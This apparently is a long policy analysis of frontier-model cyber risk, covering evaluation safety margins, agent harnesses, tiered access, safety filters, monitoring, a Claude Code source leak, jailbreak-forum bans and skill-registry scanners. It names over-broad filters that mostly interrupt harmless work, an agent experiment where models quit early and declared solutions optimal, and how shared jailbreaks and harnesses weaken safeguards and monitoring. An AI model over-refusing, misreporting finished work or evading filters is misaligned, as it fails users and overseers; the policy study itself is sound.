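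Later harness comparisons have found differences of more than 40 points, so METR's 8 points is not an upper limit. An evaluator can't turn Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gains into a margin without also knowing how the test score rises with compute. The EU code and Anthropic's current policy set no numerical margin and rely heavily on repeated assessment.

### Agents that leave their budget unused

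The scores of METR's agents had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. A plateau may mean that the model has reached its limit or that the agent has stopped doing useful work. Experiments that the research group Fulcrum published in June 2026 suggest that evaluators should check whether the agent has stopped working usefully.

In Fulcrum's *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, an agent writes instructions for composing poems, another model writes the poems, and a judge scores them against a hidden marking scheme. The agent uses the scores to work out what the judge rewards and revises its instructions. Each score uses one label from a fixed allotment. At the end, the agent submits its best instructions for testing on new topics. Fulcrum scaled the results by the gap in scores between instructions written with no guidance and those written by someone who could see the marking scheme.

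Agents used more labels when they had a larger budget, but the share they used fell sharply. Fable 5 did better than every other model with small budgets, but it didn't improve further with the largest budget, where it performed about as well as the older Opus 4.6.

In a second set of experiments, the group tried to get better results from Opus 4.6. One version of the harness intercepted each final submission, saved it and told the agent to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs with a budget of 10,000 labels, the agent eventually replied that it had run out of improvements. It kept answering the harness but stopped requesting scores, with more than half the label budget left on average. In one run, the agent declared its solution optimal after using 3,400 labels.

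Forcing the agent to use the labels also worked badly. When the harness blocked final submissions until the agent had used 95% of the labels, it used them up by retesting the same instructions in large batches.

Starting afresh worked much better. After each submission, the harness replaced the agent with a new one that had its predecessor's summary and files. Frequently condensing the agent's history had a similar effect. Fresh starts, combined with general advice and an assurance that near-perfect instructions existed, roughly doubled the score at every budget. The assurance alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 when it had 1,000 labels. The advice and assurance didn't lead Opus 4.6 to use more labels, but it spent more tokens on each one.

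Poetry is very different from network intrusion, and the assurance also gave the agent useful, true information about how high a score was possible. An attacker often won't know whether a target has a weakness, but can still tell the agent that it does. Some other methods failed, including a long instruction to try really hard and a harness in which a manager agent divided the budget among helpers.

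Given these results, evaluators should record how much of the budget an agent used and why it stopped, because a test with a generous but unused budget is in effect a much smaller test. They should also try at least one fresh start before they treat a plateau as the model's limit.

### Working out a margin

Suppose a model passes 30% of a test at release, and its developer considers a score of 50% dangerous. If a later harness removes a fifth of the 70% that were failures, the score rises by 14 points to 44%, which is still below the threshold. If a better harness removes two fifths of the original failures, the score rises by 28 points to 58% and crosses the threshold.

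If a model scores *s* at release and later techniques remove a share *r* of its failures, its new score is *s* + *r*(1 − *s*). To stay below a threshold *t*, the model must score below (*t* − *r*)/(1 − *r*) at release.

| Share of failures that later techniques remove | A release score of 30% becomes | Release score needed to stay under 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 11%, as in METR's harness work | 38% | Below about 44% |
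| 20% | 44% | Below 37.5% |
| 40% | 58% | Below about 17% |

The choice of *r* therefore determines whether the developer can release this model without further safeguards. Earlier comparisons give very different values. Human-curated skill files removed 32% to 39% of failures in three leading configurations on SkillsBench, and Codex removed 89% of the failures that GPT-5.4 had under CORE-Agent. With an *r* of 89%, even a model that failed every question at release could later exceed the threshold.

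That last figure is too pessimistic for most purposes, because it partly reflects how badly GPT-5.4 did in the first harness. A developer who tries several good harnesses before release will remove some of those failures. This raises the measured score and leaves less room for unexpected gains later, so the developer can justify a smaller margin.

Measurement error also reduces the margin. If the true score at release could be as high as 36%, removing a fifth of the failures would raise it to 48.8%, just below the 50% threshold. The calculation assumes that this threshold corresponds to a real danger, which is often harder to establish than the score.

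### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. Evaluators must match the methods of likely misusers and the harness and tools the model is expected to have in ordinary use. They must also consider how people already use similar models, if the developer knows about those uses and can't rule them out for its own model. A company releasing a capable new model after ARTEX became well known would presumably have to test it in something comparable.

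The code requires a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment and for capabilities the evaluators may have missed. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the developer explains the margin and describes the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. For example, a developer could commit to reconsidering the decision if anyone reached a certain score with a public harness.

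After release, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case has been seriously weakened. The code's examples of what could weaken the case include new tools, more computing power at the time of use, and better evaluation methods. An update requires a new full assessment, though the developer can keep any parts that are still valid. For its most capable models, the developer must provide an update at least every six months.

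One exception applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report. Affordances are what the model's surroundings let it do, and under the code they include tools and computing power. A much better public harness therefore seems to count as a change even if the weights are identical. But a developer who never looked for new harnesses could sincerely report that nothing had changed. The code lists watching software repositories and public forums as an example of suitable monitoring, but doesn't require it.

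Outside researchers may notice what the developer misses. In most cases, the code has developers give enough independent evaluators free access to a model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days.

The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

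The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's elicitation standard with what eight developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reported about their tests. The reported methods include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts at weapons-related questions. Such disclosures are useful, but they don't show whether a determined outsider could have got a much higher score.

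### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic once had an explicit rule for techniques that accumulate over time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required comprehensive testing of any model notably more capable than the last one tested this way. A model could qualify as notably more capable if six months' worth of further training and elicitation methods had accumulated, and the rule could apply to existing models as well as new ones. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect of the new methods. The tests had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible techniques.

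That policy tied the results to required safeguards. Earlier versions also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, so older models are included as long as people can still use them. It must present evidence about each model's capabilities and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. But the main part of the policy sets no standard for elicitation and doesn't explicitly require Anthropic to rerun old tests with new harnesses. The reports are more regular than the tests under the earlier rule,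 but Anthropic has more freedom over what they include.

One of the policy's goals resembles Redwood Research's comparison of red teams with outsiders. As part of its plans for models that can automate AI research, Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Meeting this goal would give the company a measurable substitute for at least part of the public, though only for jailbreaks.

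### How soon a retest would have to come

Attack frameworks have spread in much less than the six months between reports. Intruders were using ARTEX within about a month of its release, so a developer that waited for its next scheduled report could have missed the first months of misuse. Automated tests that run when a popular new harness appears would be faster, and the EU code already provides for lighter tests between full assessments.

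Retesting also gives developers a chance to change the test. METR warns that a company whose model has crossed a threshold may face strong pressure to design a new evaluation that produces the result it wants. Fixing the tasks and thresholds in advance, while allowing new harnesses, would make this harder. Outside reviewers could then see whether a score changed because of the new harness or because the standard was relaxed.

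A bad result is useful only if the developer can respond to it. With a hosted model, the developer can add safeguards, limit access or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the margin at release has to cover every later harness and any further training by users.

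## What controls on access to models can hold back

The developer of a hosted model can decide who uses it, check each request and keep records. These controls limit which models people can use prompts and harnesses with, and for how long, but they don't stop people from sharing them.

### Opening an account

A user needs an account to send a request, but the developer may know little about who holds it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended up shutting out every customer because Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need internal checks on users' nationality.

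Sharing an attack framework doesn't give anyone permission to use a hosted model, so account rules still apply. Shared access is a bigger problem for this control. Kriminal resold the use of Grok, and the attacker in the OALABS logs worked through other people's Claude installations. In both cases, the person typing had not opened the account. An identity check might have exposed the reseller, but xAI would have learned nothing from it about the reseller's customers. In the OALABS case, a check would have identified a victim instead of the attacker.

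### One model sold as two

A customer's account determines which version of a model they get. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a customer can't get Mythos by paying more.

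Anthropic introduced this split in June, when it offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In September, it still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By November, Anthropic had expanded the verification programmes, so the restricted tier seems to be growing.

Nachez explains in *Same model, different safeguards* that the safeguards are a layer of configuration, separate from the weights, that Anthropic applies while the model runs. Anthropic can therefore tighten or lift them without retraining the model. The drawback is that Fable's weights contain everything Mythos can do, so a jailbreak that got completely past Fable's safeguards would give its user something close to Mythos. If the public tier were a weaker model, a jailbreak could bring out only that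 model's abilities.

A harness by itself doesn't move a customer from one tier to the other, because its requests go through the same safeguards as requests a person types. But harnesses can make the restricted tier less important. In Booz Allen's hacking test, a cheap harness closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. If people can get similar results from a model that has no restricted tier, denying them access to Mythos limits what they can do less.

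### What the filters refuse

When a request to Fable 5 touches certain topics, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said in its June launch announcement that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively. They sometimes catch harmless requests, and they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Shared jailbreaks weaken this control directly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which get some information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unblock a wide range of hacking abilities. Before launch, government agencies, outside companies and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, and aimed to make universal jailbreaks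 very expensive to produce.

The expense of finding a jailbreak protects a model less if people share what they find, because everyone else can then copy it for free. But wide sharing helps the developer find and block the jailbreak, as OpenAI apparently did with popular ones in 2023.

Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the government's June order, with a new classifier, a program that sorts requests into those to allow and those to block. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the classifier stopped the reported technique behind the order in over 99% of cases. This figure covers one technique that Anthropic had already studied, so it is a poor guide to how the classifier would handle a new one.

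Even when nobody uses a jailbreak, a filter may not be able to tell from the text of a request who is asking. A programmer who maintains some software and an intruder who wants to attack it may both ask a model to find flaws in the software. The verification programme for Mythos deals with this by checking who the customer is, which a filter can't do.

### The pause on general release

Fable is the underlying model plus filters, so Anthropic can't offer a stronger Fable until it has filters to match. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay published on November 30 that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models while it improved its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier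 model to address security*). The pause depends on the classifiers improving, and Amodei gave no end date.

The pause is different from another decision in the same essay, to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants to use this time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Separately, Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

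Shared techniques can't weaken a pause on release, because people outside the company can't run a harness on a model they can't access. As worded, the pause covers only general release, so vetted customers could still get a new model first. Its main weakness is that it binds only one company. If another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, people can use their harnesses with that model instead.

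### What monitoring detects

Filters have to decide quickly about each request, while monitoring can take longer and look at whole sessions or at many accounts together. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to allow such monitoring. It says this retention requirement has real downsides with customers but lets it research jailbreaks and respond to them.

Sharing a technique can make misuse easier to spot. A harness such as Codex sends its own instructions and list of tools along with the user's text. Two users of the same attack framework will therefore send much of the same text, even if they work in different languages and choose different targets. Once the model's developer has recognised one of them, it can look for the shared text in requests from others. It has much less evidence for detecting a private technique with a single user.

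Recognising a framework doesn't prove misuse, however, because penetration testers use the same frameworks with permission. People also edit what they copy, as they do with skill files, so monitoring has to detect similar versions as well as exact copies.

The retention period limits how far back the developer can look. In 2023, a typical jailbreak took 23 days to reach prompt-sharing websites. If that were still true, a developer that first noticed a jailbreak there would have records that barely reached back to its first appearance. For the prompts that stayed on Discord for 142 days before reaching Reddit, a developer watching Reddit would have been almost four months too late to find records from their first appearance.

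This applies only to models that the developer hosts. The attackers who run ARTEX on cheap DeepSeek models may send a lot of recognisable text, but none of it passes through Anthropic's servers.

### When accounts are closed

Closing an account removes one person's access but doesn't stop the technique from circulating. The banned user still has the harness and can connect it to another company's model, perhaps with somewhat worse results. Other people with the same files keep their access unless the developer finds them too. A technique's popularity again helps the developer, which can search for everyone using it and close many accounts at once.

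When agents do the work, how quickly a developer closes an abusive account matters more than how many it closes. Some ARTEX intrusions took under three hours, so a review the next morning would have come too late for the victim, though it could still have protected others. If an 11-day campaign like VAPOR PANDA's depended on a hosted account, closing that account on the second day might prevent most of the attacks.

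### Switching a model off

Withdrawing a model is the most complete control. It immediately stops every technique that depends on that model, including those the developer doesn't know about. But every legitimate customer loses the model too, as happened on June 12.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak.

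If that is right, the withdrawal held back very little, because anyone interested could have used another model. But this account comes from a company that was losing business, and the government didn't set out its own evidence in its letter. Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. That argument is harder to dismiss, because if a single narrow jailbreak justified a recall, companies would in practice be unable to release capable models.

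The order had effects beyond those 19 days. A separate executive order, also from June, had set up a framework in which developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before wider release. The developer then releases the model first to "trusted partners" that it chooses with the government. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) notes that the text expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that the June withdrawal made the framework "voluntary" in name only, because developers had seen what the government could do.

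Accounts differ on how much the government decides in practice. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports a White House official's reply that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. Conner wrote in October that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

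### Where a good enough open-weight model begins

Every control described so far depends on the developer running the model. Khawam points out that publishing the weights lets others run it without those controls, although he thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. The safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos aren't part of the weights, so someone who downloaded the weights would not get them.

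An open-weight model can have this effect if it is good enough for the job, even if it doesn't match the best hosted model. The inexpensive DeepSeek models have been good enough for weakly defended targets. Restrictions on a leading model therefore hold back only the work that needs one, and there is less of that work each time someone publishes better weights.

A developer can remove some abilities before publishing a model. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, said in October that it had measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that use a security flaw) and deliberately reduced it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this frankness unusual for a model launch, but warns that nobody outside the company could check its figures before the weights came out. The reduction is part of the weights, unlike a filter, but people who download them can train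 the model further, and it isn't clear how much work restoring the ability would take.

Governments could try to ban dangerous open-weight models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews have no force unless models that fail them can be restricted. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". The article compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Peng's objection seems stronger for models published abroad than for those an American company has not yet published.

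### How far behind open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match scores that closed models have already reached. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Those gaps go back to September 1 and June 9, the release dates of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. By this measure, anyone can now download a model about as capable overall as the one the government had withdrawn in June.

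The measured gap between closed and open-weight models grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then drops suddenly. It is counted from the closed model's release, so it leaves out whatever the leading companies have built but not released.

Other estimates of the gap are longer. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Epoch AI published that estimate a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, so Moonshot's trimming of the model can't explain the longer gap. If the trimming worked, though, it may have kept the cybersecurity gap wider than the overall one.

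Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap over several years with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits only models from a particular period. An old test that most models now pass will make them look equal. The most useful figure for access controls would be the gap on a specific dangerous task, which is one reason to prefer Epoch AI's estimate here despite its narrower scope.

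Falling prices also weaken controls by making repeated attempts more affordable. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the fall is steady, an open-weight model that catches up 6.5 months later would offer the same ability at about a quarter of the original price.

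Even if the price of using a model limits an intruder to a few targets this year, it may not do so next year. Planning one of VAPOR PANDA's intrusions took 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost $11,200 at Fable 5.2's list price. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the same number would cost $2,800. Another year of 13-fold improvement would reduce that to roughly $215 for work of the same quality. Discounts for repeated text would lower all three figures.

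### An illustration of the effective lag

A shared harness can let people with an open-weight model reach a given level of ability before open-weight models could reach it on their own. In the illustrative calculation below, the 6.5 months is the middle of Epoch AI's range for cybersecurity, and the other two figures are assumptions.

Effective lag = model lag − months of progress the harness is worth + months the harness takes to spread

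6.5 − 3 + 1 = 4.5 months

Suppose a restricted model reaches some level of hacking ability, and an open-weight model would normally reach it six and a half months later. With a harness worth three months of progress, an open-weight model released three and a half months after the restricted one can match it. If the harness comes out at the same time as that open-weight model and takes a month to reach the people who want it, they have the same hacking ability four and a half months after the restricted model reached it.

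| Situation | Model lag | Harness worth | Time to spread | Effective lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 6.5 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| People already have the harness | 6.5 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| A much better harness | 6.5 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Slow spread | 6.5 | 3 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Raschka's overall gap, rounded | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

All the figures are in months. A spreading time of one month is realistic for a popular framework, since intruders were using ARTEX by the month after its release. CyberStrikeAI took up to 12 weeks to reach the suspected Russian-speaking attacker, which is close to the slow case. If a harness takes more months to spread than it is worth, the formula gives a lag longer than the model's own. The effective lag can't exceed the model lag, though, because people can wait for the better model.

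The hardest of the three numbers to estimate is the amount of model progress a harness is worth. Gundlach and colleagues found that some specialised harnesses saved as much money as two years of model progress, while other harnesses added nothing. A harness should count only if it is better than those used to measure the model lag, since the measured scores already reflect those older harnesses.

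The harness also helps people who use the restricted model. Suppose that model is at month 20 on some scale of progress and the best open-weight model is at month 13.5. If a shared harness advances both by three months, they reach 23 and 16.5, and the restricted model's lead is still 6.5 months. But users of the open-weight model can now do a task that requires month-15 capability, which they couldn't do before.

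A harness won't always help both models equally. In Hu and colleagues' tests, stronger models gained more from an elaborate harness on complex, open-ended work. If intrusion into a well-defended network resembles that work, a shared framework might widen the lead of vetted defenders who can use it with Mythos. They would find flaws faster, but this wouldn't protect an organisation that doesn't act on the findings.

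### What defenders can do with the time

The argument for accepting these restrictions is that even a few months of delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. In April, Anthropic gave about 150 organisations early access to a preview of Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. By June, these organisations had reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot. Flaws fixed before attackers get a comparable model stay fixed, whatever model or harness the attackers later use.

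The count covers flaws that organisations have found but still have to repair. The patches they publish also give systems like exploit_agent something to work from. The biggest problem is that the delay mostly helps organisations with the means to use it. Large companies with early access can search their code, while the victims of this year's attack frameworks often had weak passwords or neglected old systems. Those victims didn't need Mythos to find these problems, and another four and a half months might not have changed anything.

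The June executive order partly addresses this. Skadden notes that the government may make the most capable models available to operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Whether that helps will depend on whether these operators have staff free to fix the flaws the models find. A hospital with one overworked technician could receive a list of 60 flaws and fix only a few.

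### What legitimate users lose

One argument against broad restrictions is that most people they affect have done nothing wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that many users have complained that Fable's safeguards are too broad. Suppose, hypothetically, that filters trigger in 5% of sessions, the top of Anthropic's range, and that one session in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 sessions, the filters would interrupt 5,000, of which at most 100 could be harmful, so at least 98% of the interruptions would affect harmless work. An interruption is a minor nuisance for someone who gets a usable answer from the weaker model instead, but a security researcher may be unable to use the strongest model for the job they bought it for.

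Restrictions can also drive customers away from the companies that apply them. The June withdrawal damaged trust around the world and the damage will be hard to repair, according to an article in Lawfare. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to consider open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Customers who follow that advice move to models that no developer monitors. Their own work may be harmless, but their money and effort will help improve the open-weight models and harnesses that everyone can use.

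Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims. It also recommends that policymakers preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. The argument is good in the case of small organisations that can't get into a verification programme, but weaker for the most capable models. Publishing their weights would give defenders and attackers the same tools on the same day, and defenders usually need longer to install a fix than attackers need to try to exploit a flaw.

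How strongly each of the two cases applies depends on the control. Glasswing gave defenders a head start while keeping the model from most other people, and the flaws they reported are some evidence that they used that head start. The June order took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well, and its first trusted partners didn't get it back for two weeks, during which intruders could still use open-weight models.

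## Attempts to remove or screen shared techniques

Controls on a hosted model leave prompts and harnesses in circulation. Copyright owners, forum operators and skill registries have tried to remove or block the text and code directly. They can do this only on sites that cooperate and only with copies they recognise.

### How Claude Code's harness got out

On March 31, 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou announced that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Anthropic normally distributes the program in a compressed form that is hard for people to read, but version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, which has a competing coding agent, says the file pointed to an unprotected archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive held about 512,000 lines of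 code in some 1,900 files.

The leaked material was all harness code and included no model weights. An Anthropic spokesperson said the release had exposed no customer data or credentials, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026).

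People copied the code to GitHub within hours, but reports disagree about how many times. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks, while Kilo reports 82,000 for the main copy alone. The two sources may have counted at different times or included different repositories. The firmest number comes from GitHub's handling of Anthropic's complaint, which covered about 8,100 repositories.

### What the takedown reached

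Anthropic complained under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law that protects a website from liability if it promptly removes material a copyright owner objects to. GitHub explained in *A Better DMCA Process* that the owner must normally investigate and name each fork, because a fork can differ a lot from the original. But this network had more than 100 repositories, and Anthropic claimed that most of the forks infringed as much as the parent. GitHub therefore disabled the whole network, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026).

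Some accounts, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, describe this as 8,100 takedown requests, but the number refers to repositories.

Many of the disabled repositories contained nothing from the leak. They included forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository. One developer's fork contained only a change he had proposed to a skill, and another's held skills, examples and documentation. The Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny wrote that disabling these forks was unintentional and that the company was working with GitHub to fix the problem.

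Anthropic soon narrowed its complaint to one repository and 96 forks, APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports. Those 97 repositories were 1.2% of the original total of about 8,100. Copyright law gave Anthropic no quick way to target only the right repositories, since checking thousands of forks takes time and more appeared every hour. Takedown notices sent to GitHub often affect many repositories. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that GitHub received 2,661 notices in 2025, which affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

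The takedown made the original files harder to find and probably deterred companies that don't want leaked code in their products. But someone who intends to break into networks has little reason to fear a copyright claim, and copies had already reached decentralised platforms that don't respond to takedown notices, according to wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*.

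People looking for the remaining copies risked downloading malware. Criminals put up repositories that supposedly contained the leaked code but installed password-stealing software, according to a summary in OECD's *Claude Code Source Leak Exploited to Spread Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026). The buyers of fake jailbreaks had the same problem, because neither group had an official copy to compare with what they found.

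### Why a rewrite can escape a copyright claim

While the takedowns were still under way, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the harness in Python, a different language from the original. The result, Claw-Code, passed 100,000 stars on GitHub and was still online at the end of April.

Copyright protects the code a programmer wrote but not the method the code carries out. For example, *Inside Claude Code* describes Claude Code's memory system, in which a short index always stays in the model's context and points to longer notes that the agent opens only when it needs them. Full logs stay outside the context, where the agent can search them. Anyone can build a memory system from this description without copying Anthropic's code, and a takedown notice against the leaked files doesn't cover the description.

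Claw-Code is a harder case because it started from the leaked files. A translation of a novel needs the novelist's permission even though every word is different, and a close translation of a program may need it too. Companies that want to imitate a rival's software safely sometimes have one team write down what the original does and another write new code without seeing the original. It isn't clear that an AI agent working from the leaked code achieves a comparable separation. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code probably lacks the originality of an independent work, but calls its status "legally untested".

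Anthropic's own copyright claim also has a weakness. Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own code, and American courts have refused copyright to works made entirely by AI. If a court decided that people had contributed too little to much of the program, Anthropic might be unable to stop even exact copies of those parts. According to Jenkins, the question is whether the programmers used the AI as a tool or left the creative decisions to it.

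Even a clear win for Anthropic in court would take months or years, whereas Jin rewrote the harness in one night. AI coding agents have made rewriting so quick that a takedown may remove the copies and still leave the harness's design in wide use.

### What the leaked harness was worth with other models

Someone with an open-weight model could learn a lot from the code. It had more than 40 tools with individual permission checks, a controlling agent that gave tasks to helpers with a shared memory, and a three-stage method for compressing long conversations. The largest Reddit discussion of the leak was in a forum for people who run models on their own computers, and it focused on how to build something similar.

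How much the leak added to what people already had is less certain. Codex's harness was public, and outsiders had partly reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak. Axios considered the plans for unreleased features the main new information. Live in the Future quotes Paul Price, founder of the security company Code Wall, calling the leak "more embarrassing than detrimental." A professional Nolan consulted was more concerned, because details of Anthropic's internal systems might help capable attackers look for ways around the safeguards.

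The code could not give anyone Claude's abilities, including any Claude had gained from training inside its own harness. Nobody seems to have tested another model before and after switching to Claw-Code and published the results, so its 100,000 stars are evidence of interest rather than better performance. In experiments, harnesses refined for one model and moved unchanged to another have added four to six points. A gain of that size is a more realistic expectation than matching the performance of Claude Code running Claude.

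### Reddit's ban on its main jailbreak forum

Forum operators can remove a whole community at once. In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 users. Reddit cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. PiunikaWeb reported that members got no warning and that Discord servers were "filling up with displaced Reddit users", but gave no count. X's new terms of service, due to take effect on January 15, 2026, forbid jailbreaking.

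No published study seems to have measured where the forum's members went, but bans on other Reddit communities offer a rough guide. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) summarises studies of several such bans. After Reddit closed two hateful forums in 2015, many users left the site, and those who stayed used much less hate speech. Two other communities moved to their own websites, where fewer people took part but some of the content became more extreme. In a third comparison, two banned forums partly re-formed on Voat, a site that resembled Reddit, and members of one were much better at finding each other again than members of the other.

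*The Big Ban Theory* (2026) explains that researchers could track those moves to Voat because many people kept their usernames. The method misses anyone who chose a new name, and people who share jailbreaks have more reason than most to do so.

A fall in participation would also reduce jailbreak sharing less than it would reduce the harm from hate speech. A hateful forum does much of its harm through the number of people posting and reading, while a jailbreak forum can remain useful with a few skilled contributors. In 2023, 28 accounts probably supplied almost a fifth of the shared prompts. If the people behind those accounts moved to Discord together, the ban would mainly have cut off casual readers.

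That has some value, since casual readers are the least able to write a jailbreak themselves, but it also makes the prompts harder for developers to find. Prompts that began on Discord were already slow to reach Reddit in 2023, and with the main Reddit forum gone, they may surface even later. Whether the ban reduced successful jailbreaking depends on which effect was larger, and only the companies that run the models have the records to check.

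### How a registry scans skill files

GitHub and Reddit acted after people had posted the material, but a skill registry can check a file before listing it. The most closely studied example is ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills as they stood on May 31. Several of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

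Three scanners check each skill. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, then uses their results, the publisher's history and other information to rate the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. It rated 61.9% of skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious.

| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Share of the 206 malicious skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files in the skill's folder, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) | 72.8% |
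| Static analysis | Suspicious patterns in code and text, such as exposed passwords | 4,434 (6.6%) | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) | 6.8% |

The scanners seldom flagged the same skills. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry relying on one scanner would miss whatever that scanner misses.

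These two percentages make the disagreement look worse than it is, because SkillSpector flags about seven times as many skills as static analysis. Both flagged 3,511 skills and at least one of them flagged 33,779, which gives the 10.4% overlap. If SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did, the overlap would still have been only 13.5%. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills with just one flag. It warns about skills that could do a lot of damage if something went wrong, and many useful skills fit that description.

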